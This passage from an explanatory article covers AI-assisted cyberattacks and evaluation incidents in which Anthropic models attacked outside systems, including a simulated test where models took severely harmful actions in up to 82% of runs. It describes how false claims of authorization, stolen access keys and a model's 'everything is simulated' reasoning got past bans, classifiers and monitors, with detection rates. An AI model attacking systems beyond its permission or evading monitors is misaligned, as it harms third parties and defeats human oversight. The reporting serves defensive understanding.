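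Check Point notes that every operation in its digest came to light through the attackers' own mistakes or a provider's monitoring, and none through the victims' defenses. Careful attackers, and those who run open models on their own computers, are therefore likely to be missing from the known cases. Both crimes involved Claude, but this doesn't show that Claude is easier to deceive than other models, because Anthropic can see only how people use its own models and publishes some of what it finds.

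Attackers can sometimes get useful help without a false claim of permission, so even a complete count of attempts would not show how much the pretext helped. In another operation in Check Point's digest, criminals used Claude Code to improve software that had compromised more than 900 targets, and investigators documented no attempt to get around its safeguards. Claude mostly read and repaired code and was not directly involved in the break-ins, so it may have had less reason to object.

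The evaluation incidents come closer to having a known number of trials. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and found six in which the model attacked outsiders, or about one in 23,500. It later found the seventh among runs that the first review had missed, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no other cases of similar severity. But one in 23,500 doesn't measure how readily the models attack real systems, because in many of those runs the model may never have come across one. Anthropic doesn't report the relevant figure, which is how often models that found a real system within reach went on to attack it.

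### Bans, monitoring and restricted access

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the espionage campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organizations. After the Mexican breaches, both Anthropic and OpenAI banned the attacker's accounts. A ban stops known users, but only after at least some of the harm has occurred. Criminals can also get around bans with stolen access keys for AI services, which Check Point found they were collecting in large numbers. A stolen key lets them use a model without registering, and the misuse appears under a legitimate customer's name.

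After the espionage campaign, Anthropic improved the classifiers that look for cyberattacks, and a representative told reporters that Claude Opus 4.6 includes probes that can disrupt misuse. The company has since tested newer classifiers on transcripts of three evaluation incidents in which the models had run without them. Each classifier raised an alarm within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions openly described an attack exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

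Classifiers that block a type of activity help against false claims of authorization because they don't depend on whether the user has permission. But they also block users who do have it. Anthropic leaves these classifiers off in its own security evaluations because they would interrupt too much of the work.

Monitors that weigh context can be misled by the same false premise as the agent. Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews actions before they run, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged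 about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

Anthropic is also changing how it trains its models. It had made two versions of Mythos 5 and trained one on tasks that reward a model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle. It released the other, which employees found more usable, and now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. Anthropic also penalized unnecessary clarifying questions when training the released version. This is risky because it could discourage a model from asking who approved an action, although Anthropic hasn't tested whether the penalty contributed to the incidents.

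In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Newer models did so less often, but their rates were still high, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These two models did so only when they had concluded that the environment was fake, which was true in this test.

Anthropic has restricted access to its models' strongest hacking capabilities. It first released Claude Mythos through Project Glasswing, a program for selected organizations, and the verification program for Mythos 5.2 continues that approach. But a criminal who stole a verified customer's access key might get past the check without having to claim authorization.
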